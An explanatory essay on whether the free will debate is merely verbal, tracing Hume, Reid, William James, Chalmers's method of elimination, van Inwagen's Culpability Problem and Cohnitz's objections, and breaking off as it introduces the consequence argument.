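# Is the free will debate a dispute about definitions, and can it be settled?

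## Free will, determinism and Hume's claim that the quarrel is about words

Free will is, roughly, the control over our conduct that we need to be morally responsible for it. Philosophers disagree about what that control consists in, whether anyone has it, and whether anyone could have it if earlier events fix all later ones. The disagreement goes back to antiquity. David Hume argued in *Of Liberty and Necessity*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), that it had lasted so long because the disputants attached different ideas to the same words, and that a few clear definitions would have ended it at once. Other philosophers have since made the same diagnosis, and their opponents have replied that it avoids the problem by redefining the terms.

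### The positions

William James's *The Dilemma of Determinism*, an 1884 lecture to Harvard divinity students, contains a simple example that can be used to explain all the terms of the debate. James asked his audience to think about his walk home afterwards, for which he could take either Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street. We will suppose that he took Divinity Avenue.

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it is true, then the state of the world a century before James's birth, together with the laws, fixed that he would take Divinity Avenue. He would still have weighed the two streets and picked one, and nobody need have pushed him, but his weighing and picking would also have been fixed. Indeterminism is the thesis that at some moments the past and the laws leave more than one future open. Mickelson, Campbell and White (2023),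 in *Introduction, Wiley Companion to Free Will*, trace determinism to the Stoic theory of fate and say the word entered this debate in the nineteenth century. Hume, writing earlier, used the word "necessity".

Compatibilists hold that people could have free will even if determinism were true. On their view, James may have walked home freely even though the past had determined his route, perhaps because he took the street he wanted and would have taken the other if he had wanted that one. A compatibilist need not believe that determinism is true, or even that anyone is free. Incompatibilists hold that if determinism is true, no one has free will. Some of them are libertarians (the name has nothing to do with the political view), who add that people do have free will and conclude that determinism is false. A libertarian who thinks James chose freely would say that he could still have taken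 Oxford Street as he stood at the door of the hall.

Free will sceptics hold that no one has the free will that moral responsibility requires. Some, whom the older literature calls hard determinists, reach this view by accepting both incompatibilism and determinism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), hard determinism has fallen out of fashion, largely because the best current science suggests that determinism is probably false. Later sceptics argue that indeterminism would not help. If James turned towards Divinity Avenue because of a random event that could have gone the other way, he seems to have had no more control over his route than if the past had fixed it. Mickelson and colleagues describe another group of sceptics, who think that luck in how a person is made up at the moment of acting rules out free will, and that the remote past and chance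 are irrelevant.

The phrase "free will" has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts with the formula about control and responsibility, which it offers as neutral between theories but much too thin to be the final definition. Mickelson and colleagues warn that what one philosopher considers a neutral working definition often strikes another as begging the question. There are also two quite different pictures of control. On the first, James controls his walk if he could have taken the other street, so that his future is like a garden of forking paths. On the second, he controls it if the walking comes from him, as lifting a cup does and his heartbeat does not. Determinism threatens the first picture because it leaves only one path. It threatens the second because James's own contribution would have a further source that existed before he did. Two people who say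 "James was free" may therefore mean different things, and to that extent Hume's suspicion is reasonable.

### The squirrel, and what makes a dispute verbal

In *What Pragmatism Means* (1907), James told perhaps the most famous story about a dispute over words. He came back from a walk to find his camping party arguing over whether a man who circles a tree to see a squirrel on its trunk also goes round the squirrel. The squirrel clings to the side opposite the man and moves as fast as he does, so the trunk is always between them.

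The party had split evenly and wanted James to break the tie. He said the answer depended on what they meant by "going round". If they meant passing from the north of the squirrel to its east, south and west, then back to its north, the man goes round it. If they meant being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left, he does not, because the squirrel always keeps its belly towards him. Nobody in the party had a false belief about the man, the tree or the squirrel.

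David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, gives a general account of cases like this one. A dispute is verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means, and substantive if it remains when they agree on the meanings of their words. The campers' dispute was verbal, because they would have had nothing left to argue over if they had agreed about "go round". Chalmers points out that people can have either kind of dispute over the same sentence. Two campers might agree about "go round" and still argue over "the man goes round the squirrel" because one of them thinks the animal is a mouse. Strictly, then, we can ask whether particular people arguing about free will, such as Hume and one of his opponents, are having a verbal dispute, but it makes little sense to ask whether "Do people have free will?" is itself a verbal question.

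A dispute can be partly, rather than wholly, about words. Two people can mean different things by "free" and also disagree about whom it is fair to punish. Agreeing on a definition would then resolve only some of their disagreement.

Some verbal disputes are important. A verbal dispute is merely verbal when nothing important depends on how people use the word, as in the squirrel case. Chalmers contrasts such disputes with arguments over what counts as "murder", "marriage" or "torture". A philosopher may be able to clear these up by distinguishing senses, but a court or a public that applies the word to an act will then treat the people involved differently. "Free" looks more like "torture" than like "round", since calling an act free is often a step towards blaming someone for it. So even a proof that the free will debate is verbal would not show that it is merely verbal. Hume conflated the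 two when he called the whole controversy "merely verbal".

One or two of the campers called James's answer a "shuffling evasion" and said that they meant plain English "round". Their complaint is more reasonable than it sounds, because they took the word to have a correct meaning in English, and one can investigate that. But that is a different task from James's, and people call at least three different tasks "defining".

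A lexical definition, as the online reference work Philosophy Pages calls it, reports how people already use a word, and it is correct to the extent that it captures that usage. A stipulative definition assigns a meaning, as when a mathematician writes "let a *grue number* be any prime above ten". It cannot be false, though it can be useless. An explication, as philosophers following Rudolf Carnap call it, falls between the two. It starts from a word's existing meaning and proposes a change for some purpose, and it is judged by whether the change serves that purpose. The philosopher Manuel Vargas defends a revised concept of free will in this spirit. In an essay on the debate in The Philosophers' Magazine, he imagines someone in the fourteenth century insisting that natural philosophy must either vindicate the pre-chemical theory of water or weaken the meaning of "water". People instead changed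 the theory and kept using the word for the same substance.

Someone might define "free" as doing what one wants without anyone preventing it. This could be a report of usage, a stipulation, or a proposed improvement on the usual meaning. If it is a report, evidence about how English speakers use the word could refute it. If it is a stipulation, it cannot be wrong, but it cannot refute a libertarian either, because the libertarian can stipulate a different meaning. If it is an improvement, it needs an account of what the word is for, and the parties may well disagree about that.

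### Hume's reconciling project

Hume infers from the length of the controversy that the two sides attach different ideas to their words. People's mental faculties are much alike, he argues, or there would be no point in reasoning together. If people also meant the same things by their words, they could not keep disagreeing for two thousand years while each side looked everywhere for arguments and put them to the other. He allows an exception for questions beyond human capacity, such as the origin of worlds, where people may argue for ever because they cannot find out the answer. He thinks the exception does not cover liberty, which is a matter of common life and experience.

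He then defines the two terms, starting with necessity. According to Hume, when one body moves another, an observer finds only that events of one sort regularly follow events of another, and that the mind comes to infer one from the other. He argues that this regularity and inference are all anyone can mean by necessity, even in physics, and that both are also found in human conduct. A prisoner planning an escape would rather work on the stone and iron than on the gaoler, because he thinks the gaoler is less likely to give way. Someone who leaves a purse of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon does not expect to find it there an hour later. When people behave out of character, those who know them look for a hidden cause, such as a toothache when a kindly man gives a peevish answer, just as they might look for a grain of dust in a stopped clock. Everyone relies on other people, and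 so treats human action as necessary in Hume's sense, even if they deny it.

Hume defines liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will". James had this power at the door of the lecture hall because he would walk down whichever street he chose, Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street. He would have lacked it if somebody had locked him in. Hume says that everyone who is not a prisoner in chains has this kind of liberty, and that nobody denies it. The definition doesn't specify what determines the choice, so James can have liberty even if his choice follows regularly from his motives and character. In Hume's view, liberty defined as the absence of necessity is the same thing as chance, a merely negative word for something that everyone agrees does not exist.

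That is why, according to Hume, everyone has agreed all along. He still has to explain why so many people say otherwise. His explanation is that they imagine they perceive some stronger tie between cause and effect in material things. They feel no such tie between motive and action in their own minds, so they infer that the will is exempt. If Hume is right, their mistake is to think they perceive this tie in material things.

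This argument clarifies less than it first appears to, partly because of the kind of definition Hume offers. He writes as if he were reporting what people mean by "liberty", but he also requires that any definition be consistent with plain matter of fact and with itself. A report of usage need not meet either condition. A dictionary can correctly define a witch as a woman with magical powers, although no such women exist. People might likewise use "free" for a power that nobody has, or even for one that makes no sense, and some free will sceptics think they do. Hume's requirement rules out these sceptics' view from the start. His definition may be a good improvement on the ordinary meaning of the word, but it is not obviously a description of it.

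Hume's argument also depends heavily on his theory of causation. He offers to give up the whole controversy if anyone can define a cause without including a necessary connection with its effect, and show where the idea comes from. He also says that the question can never be settled while people suppose they have some further idea of necessity in material things. So he can secure the agreement he promises about liberty only by first winning an argument about what causation is. An opponent can understand his definitions fully and still think that Hume loses that argument. Hume grants that someone might claim to find something further in matter, but replies that this could have no consequences for morality.

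### Three replies

Thomas Reid, Hume's fellow Scot and his most careful early critic, defines a moral agent's liberty as "a power over the determinations of his own will" in *On the Liberty of Moral Agents*, part of a book of 1788. On Hume's account, James is free if he walks where he wills to walk. Reid also requires that James have power over what he wills. If James's decision to take Divinity Avenue was the necessary consequence of something involuntary in his mind, or of his circumstances, then he was not free in Reid's sense, even if nothing hindered his walk. In the words of the philosopher Keith Lehrer, the power is not merely to do what one wills but to determine what one wills.

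Defenders of necessity answered with an argument that Reid traces to Thomas Hobbes. Having power over one's will could only mean that one may will something if one wills to, which requires a prior act of will, and another before that, without end. They concluded that liberty can only mean acting as one wills. Reid replies that this argument is circular because it relies on the definition it is supposed to support. He lists three common senses of liberty: freedom from physical confinement, as when a prisoner loses his fetters; freedom from legal obligation; and freedom from necessity. The regress arises for the first sense, which never applied to the will. In the third sense, the cause of the decision is the person, not an earlier decision. Reid says everyone must judge for himself whether this is intelligible. He finds it so, but many later philosophers have found it difficult to understand.

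Reid is useful here because he accepts half of Hume's diagnosis. He complains that ambiguous words have "much darkened" the writings on this subject, and he spends a chapter on how "cause", "power" and "action" became so ambiguous. He understands Hume's sense of liberty, lists it among three meanings of the word, and agrees that it applies to the man in fetters. James's campers could settle their dispute about the squirrel by noticing that "round" had two meanings, without adopting each other's. If Reid's dispute with Hume had been of the same kind, distinguishing the meanings of "liberty" should have ended it. But Reid still had to ask whether a person's decision is always the necessary consequence of his constitution and circumstances, or whether he often has the power to decide either way.

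They also disagree about blame, and this disagreement hardly depends on the word "liberty". Hume argues that blame requires necessity. We blame people for actions that flow from something lasting in their character, and if an action had no such cause, the person who did it would be as untainted after a horrid crime as at birth. Reid says he feels pity, not disapproval, for a man whom necessity has determined to do ill, since the fault lies in a constitution that the man did not make. Both can describe the man in the same terms, including the regular connection between his motives and his deeds, and still disagree about whether he deserves blame.

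In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, published the same year as Reid's essay, Immanuel Kant called the compatibilist's version of freedom a "wretched subterfuge". The Philosophers' Magazine lists the phrase alongside later insults, including Wallace Matson's remark that compatibilism is the most flabbergasting case of changing the subject in the history of sophistry. If the charge is that compatibilists changed the meaning of "free will", it assumes that the term already had a fixed meaning. Whether it did depends on how people used the term, which insults cannot show. Vargas's example of water is a fair reply to this version of the charge. But the charge can also mean that the freedom compatibilists describe is too weak to make anyone responsible, which is a moral objection that Vargas's example does not address.

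James's reply in his 1884 lecture is the most direct challenge to Hume, because James agrees that the word "freedom" has become useless. He distinguishes the old "hard" determinists, who spoke openly of fatality and bondage, from the "soft" determinists of his own day, who say that determinism's real name is freedom. By freedom they may mean acting without external constraint, which is close to Hume's definition, or acting rightly, or acquiescing in the law of the whole. James says that in any of these senses we are sometimes free and sometimes not, and there is no problem to discuss. He calls all this "a quagmire of evasion" that has smothered "an issue of fact and not of words". His remedy is to stop using the word "freedom". Chalmers later proposed a similar general test for verbal disputes, the method of elimination, in which the disputed word is banned to see whether the parties can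 still state a disagreement.

James thinks that determinists and indeterminists can state their disagreement without the word "free". He imagines walking home by Divinity Avenue. The powers that govern the universe then annihilate those ten minutes and put him back at the door, with everything exactly as it was, and this time he takes Oxford Street. Determinists believe that one of these two histories was impossible from eternity, while indeterminists believe that both were possible until he chose.

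Hume and James both treat "chance" as a negative term. Hume concludes that it names nothing real. James takes it to mean only that nothing guaranteed the event in advance, and he sees no reason why a choice of streets should not be like that. It is hard to find a word whose meaning would explain their disagreement, since Hume believes that every event has a cause with which it is necessarily connected and James is prepared to deny it.

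James has shown that determinism is a substantive issue, but it does not follow that it is the real subject of the free will debate. A compatibilist can agree that the issue is substantive and add that James's responsibility for his walk does not depend on whether determinism is true. Mickelson and colleagues describe how, between about 1965 and 1985, philosophers turned from asking whether determinism is true to asking whether it conflicts with free will, and James's two histories do not answer that second question. Mickelson and colleagues also report that philosophers now hold radically different views of what "determinism" should mean, which counts against James's assurance that the word is unambiguous.

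James raises a further difficulty for himself. In 1884 he admits that no observation could reveal which of the two walks was the impossible one, and that a world where chance decided other people's choices would look to him exactly like this one. In *What Pragmatism Means* he lists "fated or free?" among the disputes that never end, and says that a dispute is idle if no practical difference follows from one side's being right. By that rule, his issue of fact might count as idle. The earlier lecture does look for a difference, in the regrets people feel when they wish that something had gone otherwise, and in what those regrets could amount to if nothing else had been possible. That is again a question about how to judge what people do, on which Hume and Reid disagreed.

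The length of the quarrel is therefore weaker evidence for Hume's conclusion than he thought. Ambiguity can prolong an argument, as the campers found, and Reid's list is good evidence that it prolonged this one. But Hume's inference works only if nothing else could have done so. James offers a rival explanation, that no evidence could ever decide between determinism and indeterminism, so people fall back on whichever world seems more rational to them. The philosopher Saul Smilansky suggests another in The Philosophers' Magazine, that even philosophers who agree about the different notions of free will may be temperamentally inclined to set a high or low standard. Either would keep people arguing even if they understood each other perfectly, and either would fit later surveys, which find that a majority of philosophers are compatibilists but that they are far from unanimous.

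Near the end of his text, Hume raises an objection to his own theory. If a chain of necessary causes runs from the Creator to every human decision, then either no action is criminal or the Creator shares the guilt. Hume replies to the first possibility that people feel approval and blame by nature, and that no speculation about the whole universe will change this. He has no answer to how the Creator could avoid being the author of sin. He says that this question has exceeded all the power of philosophy until now, and he does not suggest that a definition would help.

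## Stating the dispute without the words "free will": Chalmers's test

James gave up the word "freedom" and could still say what he and the determinists disagreed about. In a 2011 paper, Chalmers turned this approach into a procedure for any disputed word, and free will was the first philosophical dispute he tried it on. The procedure depends on his definition of a verbal dispute, which he chose because more obvious definitions give the wrong answer in cases that resemble the free will debate.

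### Why the source of a dispute matters

On one obvious definition, two people have a verbal dispute when they make different claims with the same sentence and each would accept the other's claim. James's ruling on the squirrel suggests this definition. Chalmers changes the story to show that it is too narrow. Suppose that all the campers intend to use "go round" in whatever sense English speakers give it, and that English speakers give it only one, passing from north to east to south to west. Then half the campers assert the claim that the other half deny, and those who deny it are wrong. But they all still agree about how the man and the squirrel moved. They disagree only because some of them have misunderstood "go round", and a good dictionary would settle the matter. Chalmers calls this the deferential squirrel case, because the campers defer to their community about the meaning, and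 he counts it as a verbal dispute.

On another definition, a dispute is verbal if the parties agree once we replace the disputed word with what each of them says it means. But people can't define most of the words they use. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby Dick*, insists that a whale is a fish, while granting that it has lungs and warm blood and that other fish do not. Even if neither could define "fish", he and the naturalist Linnaeus could agree about all of the whale's anatomy and differ only over whether to group animals by outward likeness or by what matters to biology.

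That is why Chalmers defines a verbal dispute by its source, as one that arises wholly in virtue of a disagreement about meaning. He means more by "in virtue of" than "caused by". Two people might quarrel over a word, come to hate each other, and then contradict each other about everything else, but their later quarrels would not be verbal. As a rough check, he suggests asking whether the parties, if reasonable, would agree about the sentence once they agreed about the word.

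The deferential case is probably closer to the free will debate than James's story is. Compatibilists and incompatibilists often both claim to use "free will" in its ordinary sense. If the phrase has a single ordinary sense, one side has misunderstood it and is saying something false. The dispute could still be verbal on Chalmers's definition. Finding out what the phrase ordinarily means would show which side uses it correctly, but not whether the two sides disagree about anything else.

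Someone might refuse to call the deferential case verbal, since one camper is right about whether the man goes round the squirrel and another is wrong. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, a revised version of the paper, Chalmers offers to call such disputes "schmerbal" instead. He needs only the observation that sorting out the language would end them. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, objects more seriously that the definition requires speakers to have beliefs about what their words mean. Young children probably lack such beliefs, since they use words competently before they can make judgements about language. Cohnitz prefers the rough check, which Chalmers also falls back on for such speakers. For adult philosophers arguing over "free will", it makes little difference whether we use the definition or the rough check.

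### Banning the word

In Chalmers's method of elimination, the parties stop using the suspect word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about. This disagreement must be part of their original one and must not itself be about words. If they find such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a substantive dispute close by. If they can't find one, it was wholly verbal, though Chalmers makes an exception for very basic words.

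In the revised paper, Chalmers gives the example of a dispute over whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone. Without the word "alone", the parties can still disagree about whether anyone helped Oswald in his plan to kill Kennedy, so their dispute is substantive. When people disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, it is much harder to find a sentence without the word "planet" that they still disagree about.

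The new disagreement counts as part of the old one if settling it, either way, would lead reasonable parties to agree about the original sentence. Chalmers excludes disagreements that would do this only by changing how people want to use a term. For example, one person might want to keep the term "free will" because it is useful in judging actions, while another might want to deny that anyone has free will because the term encourages retributive punishment. Chalmers considers their disagreement about what the term ought to mean substantive, but it is not evidence that they had disagreed about anything except the term.

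The parties also have to give up close relatives of the banned word. An incompatibilist who gives up "free will" and then says that determinism rules out "acting freely" has only reworded the original claim. If it is unclear whether the new disagreement is about words, the parties ban the suspect words in it and try again. Someone has to judge at each stage whether the disagreement is substantive, so the method is not mechanical. Chalmers offers it only as a way of using clear cases to decide unclear ones.

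Chalmers has a version of the test for questions of the form "What is freedom?", which uses subscripts. Suppose one party says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and the other says it is the ability to ultimately originate one's choices. They drop the word "freedom" and call the first ability freedom1 and the second freedom2. Both can agree that James had freedom1 at the door of the lecture hall, and perhaps that he lacked freedom2 if determinism is true. They may still disagree about whether James needed freedom2 to be responsible for his walk, or about whether freedom1 is what people really value. If they instead agree that freedom1 gives people a weaker kind of responsibility and is worth something, and that freedom2 would be worth more if anyone had it, then they were only using one word for two abilities.

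Hume's liberty is close to freedom1 and Reid's is close to freedom2. They still disagree about blame when the two senses have separate names, so their dispute was at least partly substantive.

### Different results for different philosophers

In a footnote, Chalmers names some pairs of philosophers for whom the test might give different results, including P. F. Strawson and his son Galen. P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that holding people responsible rests on attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which we neither could nor should give up if we came to believe in determinism. Galen Strawson argued in 1986 that nobody can be truly responsible for what they do, because nobody is responsible for being the way they are. If the two stopped using the phrase "free will", they would still disagree about whether people can be morally responsible for actions that the past has fixed.

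J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom, by contrast, may disagree only about how much responsibility the phrase "free will" implies. Smart thought that praise and blame make sense in a deterministic world because they influence how people behave. Pereboom denies that people have free will, but he is mainly denying basic desert, the idea that people deserve blame or punishment simply for what they knowingly did, whatever good or harm the blame does. The two could agree that determinism leaves room for a modest degree of responsibility, but not for enough to justify retributive punishment. Chalmers says only that this diagnosis might apply to them, and he doesn't check their texts.

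Chalmers thinks that the question of what a person could have done is more central for John Fischer and Peter van Inwagen. They are a slightly awkward choice because Fischer is famous for arguing that people could be responsible even if determinism made them unable to do otherwise, so he and van Inwagen would disagree about responsibility as well as ability.

These results support Chalmers's point that whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it. Hume claimed that the whole controversy was about words, and one substantive dispute, like the Strawsons', refutes that. Much of the debate could still be verbal, and Chalmers himself thinks that verbal disputes beset the literature on free will and on almost every other question of the form "What is X?".

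People can also agree only verbally. A compatibilist who thinks that James took the street he wanted, and a libertarian who thinks that nothing had settled which street he would take, may both say that he walked home freely. Their agreement on that sentence gives them no reason to notice how little else they agree on. Banning the word "freely" would also expose this kind of verbal agreement.

### Where the words run out

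A dispute can be more than verbal even if the parties can't restate it without the disputed word. Chalmers imagines a language whose only predicate is "tall". If its speakers ban that word, they can't say anything relevant to whether someone is tall, but they may still have had a real disagreement about that person's height.

English is much richer, but Chalmers thinks that some disputes can't be restated in it either. Suppose a Kantian says that an act is right if it has a certain relation to duty, and a consequentialist says that it is right if it has certain consequences. Without the word "right", they can still say that they disagree about what people ought to do. If they also give up "ought" and every other moral word, they can only describe the act and its results, and they may agree about all of that. Yet they still seem to disagree about morality. Chalmers calls this a bedrock dispute,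 meaning a substantive dispute that nobody can restate in more basic terms. He thinks that the dispute over whether mice are conscious may be another.

He also thinks that people can rarely defend a dispute by calling it bedrock. If two people agree on everything else about a vehicle and still argue about whether it is a car, they are arguing about the word "car". He is less definite about "free", and allows in the paper that some philosophers, perhaps Kantians, regard it as bedrock. In slides that share the revised paper's title, he groups "free" with "physicalism" and "semantic", and contrasts these with "right", "conscious" and "exist", which he considers bedrock. It seems right that "free" is not bedrock, since people who argue about free will can nearly always say more about what they disagree on. But their explanations tend to lead to one of two other words that might be bedrock.

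One is "ought". If the Strawsons give up "free will", they can still argue about whether people are morally responsible. Without "morally responsible", they can argue about whether people deserve blame, and without "deserve", about whether we ought to blame people even when it would do no good. They are then in the same position as the Kantian and the consequentialist.

The other is "could". If James's critics may not ask whether he could have taken Oxford Street, they will ask whether he was able to, or whether it was in his power, which is nearly the same question. Chalmers includes some concepts of possibility among his candidates for bedrock, but many compatibilists have held that "could" is not a bedrock word. They take "James could have taken Oxford Street" to mean roughly that he would have taken it if he had wanted to, which is a claim about his physical abilities and surroundings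 as much as about his will. Incompatibilists reply that this isn't what they were asking. So people who disagree about free will are also likely to disagree about whether "could" is a bedrock word.

Chalmers has no foolproof way to tell whether a concept is bedrock. If a concept keeps turning up when philosophers analyse other concepts, and resists analysis itself, that is some evidence that it is bedrock, but someone may later find an analysis. He says his method reduces disputes to disagreements involving bedrock concepts and disagreements about which concepts are bedrock, and that both are as hard as anything in philosophy. The test can help the Strawsons find out what they disagree about, but not who is right.

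### Van Inwagen's advice

In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, a 2023 lecture, van Inwagen (2025) tells philosophers to stop using the phrase "free will", although he is one of the best-known incompatibilists and does not want to dismiss the problem.

Van Inwagen thinks that a philosophical term should either have its ordinary sense or be a well-defined technical term, and that "free will" is neither. In ordinary English it has a clear meaning only in the phrase "of one's own free will". If Sally signed a contract of her own free will, nobody threatened her into it. People obviously do some things without being threatened, so that can't be what philosophers are arguing about. Van Inwagen says that Sally wouldn't understand a newspaper headline saying that psychologists have shown free will to be an illusion, even if she thought she did. The phrase lost its meaning as it passed from learned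 writing into ordinary speech, as "energy" did on its way into acupuncture. He grants that most people would deny that we have free will if our conscious decisions turned out not to cause our actions. But he thinks this concedes little, since a person can know one condition for using a term without knowing what it means.

According to van Inwagen, philosophers from the 1960s to the 1980s shared a technical definition, on which a person acted freely if he did something and could have done otherwise. He thinks "acted freely" was an abbreviation for this, so the definition could not be mistaken. Later philosophers treated it as a theory of what free will is, and corrected it by adding that a free person must be the ultimate source of his actions, or something similar. Van Inwagen had made the same complaint in a 2015 lecture in Münster, published with critical essays and his replies in *Peter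 van Inwagen* (Jansen and Näger 2018). In the lecture, he imagines philosophers quarrelling over what "realism" really is. One says it is the doctrine that universals exist, and another that it is the doctrine that there is a material world outside the mind, but they are only telling each other how they use a technical term.

He replaces the problem of free will with two problems. Suppose someone is deciding between two courses of action and cannot take both. If determinism is true, can that person be able to take one and also able to take the other? And if people in that position are always unable to take at least one of the two, has anything ever been anyone's fault? In James's case, the first problem is whether, if determinism is true, James was able to take Divinity Avenue and also able to take Oxford Street. This doesn't require that he was able to walk down both at once.

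Van Inwagen's lecture in Jansen and Näger's volume presents these problems as a paradox. There are seemingly unanswerable arguments that determinism would rule out such a pair of abilities, that indeterminism would too, and that nothing is anyone's fault unless people sometimes have both abilities. But it seems obvious that some things are somebody's fault. Either one of the arguments contains a mistake or nothing is anyone's fault, and van Inwagen says he has given up on finding out which. He calls this the Culpability Problem, but says any other name would do.

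The word "free" does not occur in this paradox, so it cannot be the source of the whole difficulty. Van Inwagen also avoids "could have", because it is ambiguous. If a politician tells a colleague, "You could have ended my career," he may mean that the colleague spoke carelessly to the press and nearly ended it by accident, or that the colleague had the chance to take revenge and didn't. Only the second meaning is about what the colleague was able to do.

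James's story about his walk home has this ambiguity. If the universe went back to the moment at the door and he took Oxford Street this time, that would show that he might have taken it, but not obviously that he had been able to, since a free will sceptic could say that he had simply been subject to chance. Van Inwagen makes a related complaint about the compatibilist Daniel Dennett, who takes incompatibilists to assume that responsible people could have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances. Van Inwagen says that incompatibilists assumed that responsible people were able to act differently, and that if "could have" here means "might have", the claim Dennett attributes to them was their conclusion.

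His advice is less neutral than it looks, because following it also settles what the debate is about. Someone who thinks a responsible person must be the ultimate source of his actions will not find that concern in either of van Inwagen's two problems. Van Inwagen suspects that much recent work would have no content left without the phrase "free will," and that may be true of some of it. But Galen Strawson can ask whether anybody is ultimately responsible for what they do, and that question is no more about the word "free" than van Inwagen's are.

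### Explaining why the question feels open

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, makes a different proposal in *Dissolving the Question*. He starts with the question of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. A philosopher can correctly point out that the two sides expect the same observations, but people may still feel that there is something left to know. Yudkowsky wants to explain that feeling. His rough model is a neural network with a central unit that stands for "sound" and outer units that stand for observable facts, such as vibrations in the air and somebody hearing them. Even when every outer unit has a value, the central unit may still be unsettled, and to a person whose brain works this way, that feels like an unanswered question.

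Yudkowsky then sets free will as homework. The task is to describe, step by step, the mental processes that produce the intuitions behind the debate. He excludes arguments about whether people have free will, whether it is compatible with determinism, or whether the concept makes sense, as well as guesses about why evolution might have favoured people who believed in it. He says that anyone who still has a vague sense of an unanswered question has not finished.

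This would be useful, particularly for a pair like Smart and Pereboom. If they agree about everything except the phrase "free will", an explanation like the one about the central unit could show why they still think they disagree. It would help less with the Strawsons' disagreement, because we could know exactly how the brain produces resentment and still wonder whether anyone deserves it. Explaining how people come to believe something also does not usually show that the belief is false. For example, there can still be a tree in front of people even if we can explain how the visual system makes them believe there is one.

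Yudkowsky's view also conflicts with what Chalmers says about bedrock. When two people agree on everything they can state in other words, a question may still seem to be left over. Yudkowsky would suspect a quirk in how their minds work, while Chalmers would allow that they may have reached a real question in terms too basic to replace. The feeling that a question remains is the same in both cases, so they can't use it to tell which case they are in.

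### Are the new words any better?

One worry is that people dispute all these replacements too. Robert Kane, a libertarian, argues that if free will were only the ability to do otherwise, philosophers would never settle whether it is compatible with determinism, because "able to do otherwise" is a problematic phrase. He concludes that free will must also involve ultimate responsibility. Van Inwagen rejects this conclusion because he thinks there is no concept of free will for ultimate responsibility to be part of. That doesn't answer the worry about "able". According to the Münster lecture in Jansen and Näger's volume, the word does have several senses. For example, a concert pianist stranded on an island without a piano is able to play in one sense and unable to in another.

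Van Inwagen picks out the sense he wants by considering promises. Alice will lose her job unless she gets to work tomorrow, and she asks Tim for a lift. Tim is in a position to promise her one only if he believes he is able to give it. The stranded pianist can't promise to play this evening, so in this sense he isn't able to. This method separates the two senses well and is neutral in the debate, since people who believe in determinism make promises as readily as anyone else. For the same reason, it doesn't help settle whether determinism would make Tim's belief false.

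Chalmers accepts that a new word may be as troublesome as the old one. If it is, he would ban it too, and keep going in the hope of reaching words that both sides use in the same way. He thinks people in practice contest the new words less than the old ones, but he gives no guarantee.

A different objection is that the test leaves out the main question. Two people might agree about everything freedom1 and freedom2 involve but say they still disagree about which is really freedom. Chalmers asks what could depend on the answer. If they want to know which one English speakers call "freedom", they need linguistics or a survey, and if they want to know which one fits their own concept, they need psychology. He grants that more could depend on a question like this if, for example, someone offered a prize that paid out only if the man goes round the squirrel. But the judges could award the prize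 by finding out how people use "go round", a method that would not work for finding out where an asteroid is.

Chalmers grants that how people use a word can be evidence about other things. If people value what they call "freedom", and the word turns out to refer to freedom1, that is some reason to think that freedom1 is valuable. His reply is convincing when two people already agree about what each kind of freedom is worth and whom it would be right to blame, but most philosophers who argue about free will do not agree on these things. Anyone who thinks that "free" is a bedrock word will also say that Chalmers has assumed that it is not.

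Cohnitz thinks the exception for bedrock is too lenient. He borrows an example from another of Chalmers's papers, in which humans and Martians look at two apples on an otherwise bare table. The humans say there are two objects. The Martians say there are three, because they count the two apples together as a further object. Chalmers has them settle the dispute by agreeing that there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects". Cohnitz replies that this may not work, because each species might have its own basic concept of existence and be unable to acquire the other's. Both would then go on insisting that they are right about how many objects there really are. By Chalmers's test, they would have reached bedrock and their dispute would be substantive, but Cohnitz thinks they would still be talking past each other.

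Cohnitz therefore separates two kinds of conceptual disagreement. A shallow one would disappear if the parties, being fully rational, distinguished meanings available to both of them. A deep one also comes from a difference in meaning, but the parties have no distinction available that would remove it. In his free will example, two philosophers disagree over whether a kleptomaniac steals freely. Like Chalmers, he advises them to distinguish senses of acting freely and see whether the dispute goes away. If it doesn't, they might have a substantive disagreement or a deep conceptual one. Cohnitz says that they can't use his distinctions to determine which, and that they would need independent evidence.

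Chalmers argues that people can share a basic concept and apply it very differently. One person may think that flies are conscious and another that only humans are, although both mean the same thing by "conscious". In the same way, two people could share a concept of desert and disagree about whether anyone has ever deserved anything. This shows that their disagreement needn't be conceptual, though it still might be. Chalmers says he has no conclusive argument against those who deny that some concepts are more basic than others.

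Cohnitz's worry seems less damaging to disputes about blame than to disputes about ability. Suppose one judge thinks a thief deserves prison whether or not it does any good, and another thinks nobody ever deserves that. They can't both get the outcome they want, even if each has a concept of desert that the other can't acquire. Now suppose two people agree about what James wanted, what he would have done if he had wanted something else, and whether to blame him, but disagree about whether he was able to take Oxford Street. It is harder to find a similar conflict between them. Perhaps they share a concept of ability and one of them is misapplying it, or perhaps they have two different concepts, and it is hard to see how they could find out which.

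## An attempted proof that determinism rules out free will, and its dependence on the word "able"

Van Inwagen argues that if determinism is true, James wasn't both able to take Divinity Avenue and able to take Oxford Street. His argument, known as the consequence argument, is probably the most famous in the modern debate. It doesn't use the phrase "free will", so if it works, incompatibilists don't first have to win a dispute about what that phrase means. But it does use "able" or "has a choice about", and many compatibilists reply that it works only if those words mean what incompatibilists take them to mean.

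### The argument in words and in symbols

If determinism is true, James's walk down Divinity Avenue was a consequence of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. What happened before he was born was not up to him, and neither were the laws. So the consequences of these things, including his walk, were not up to him either. The same argument applies to everything anyone does.

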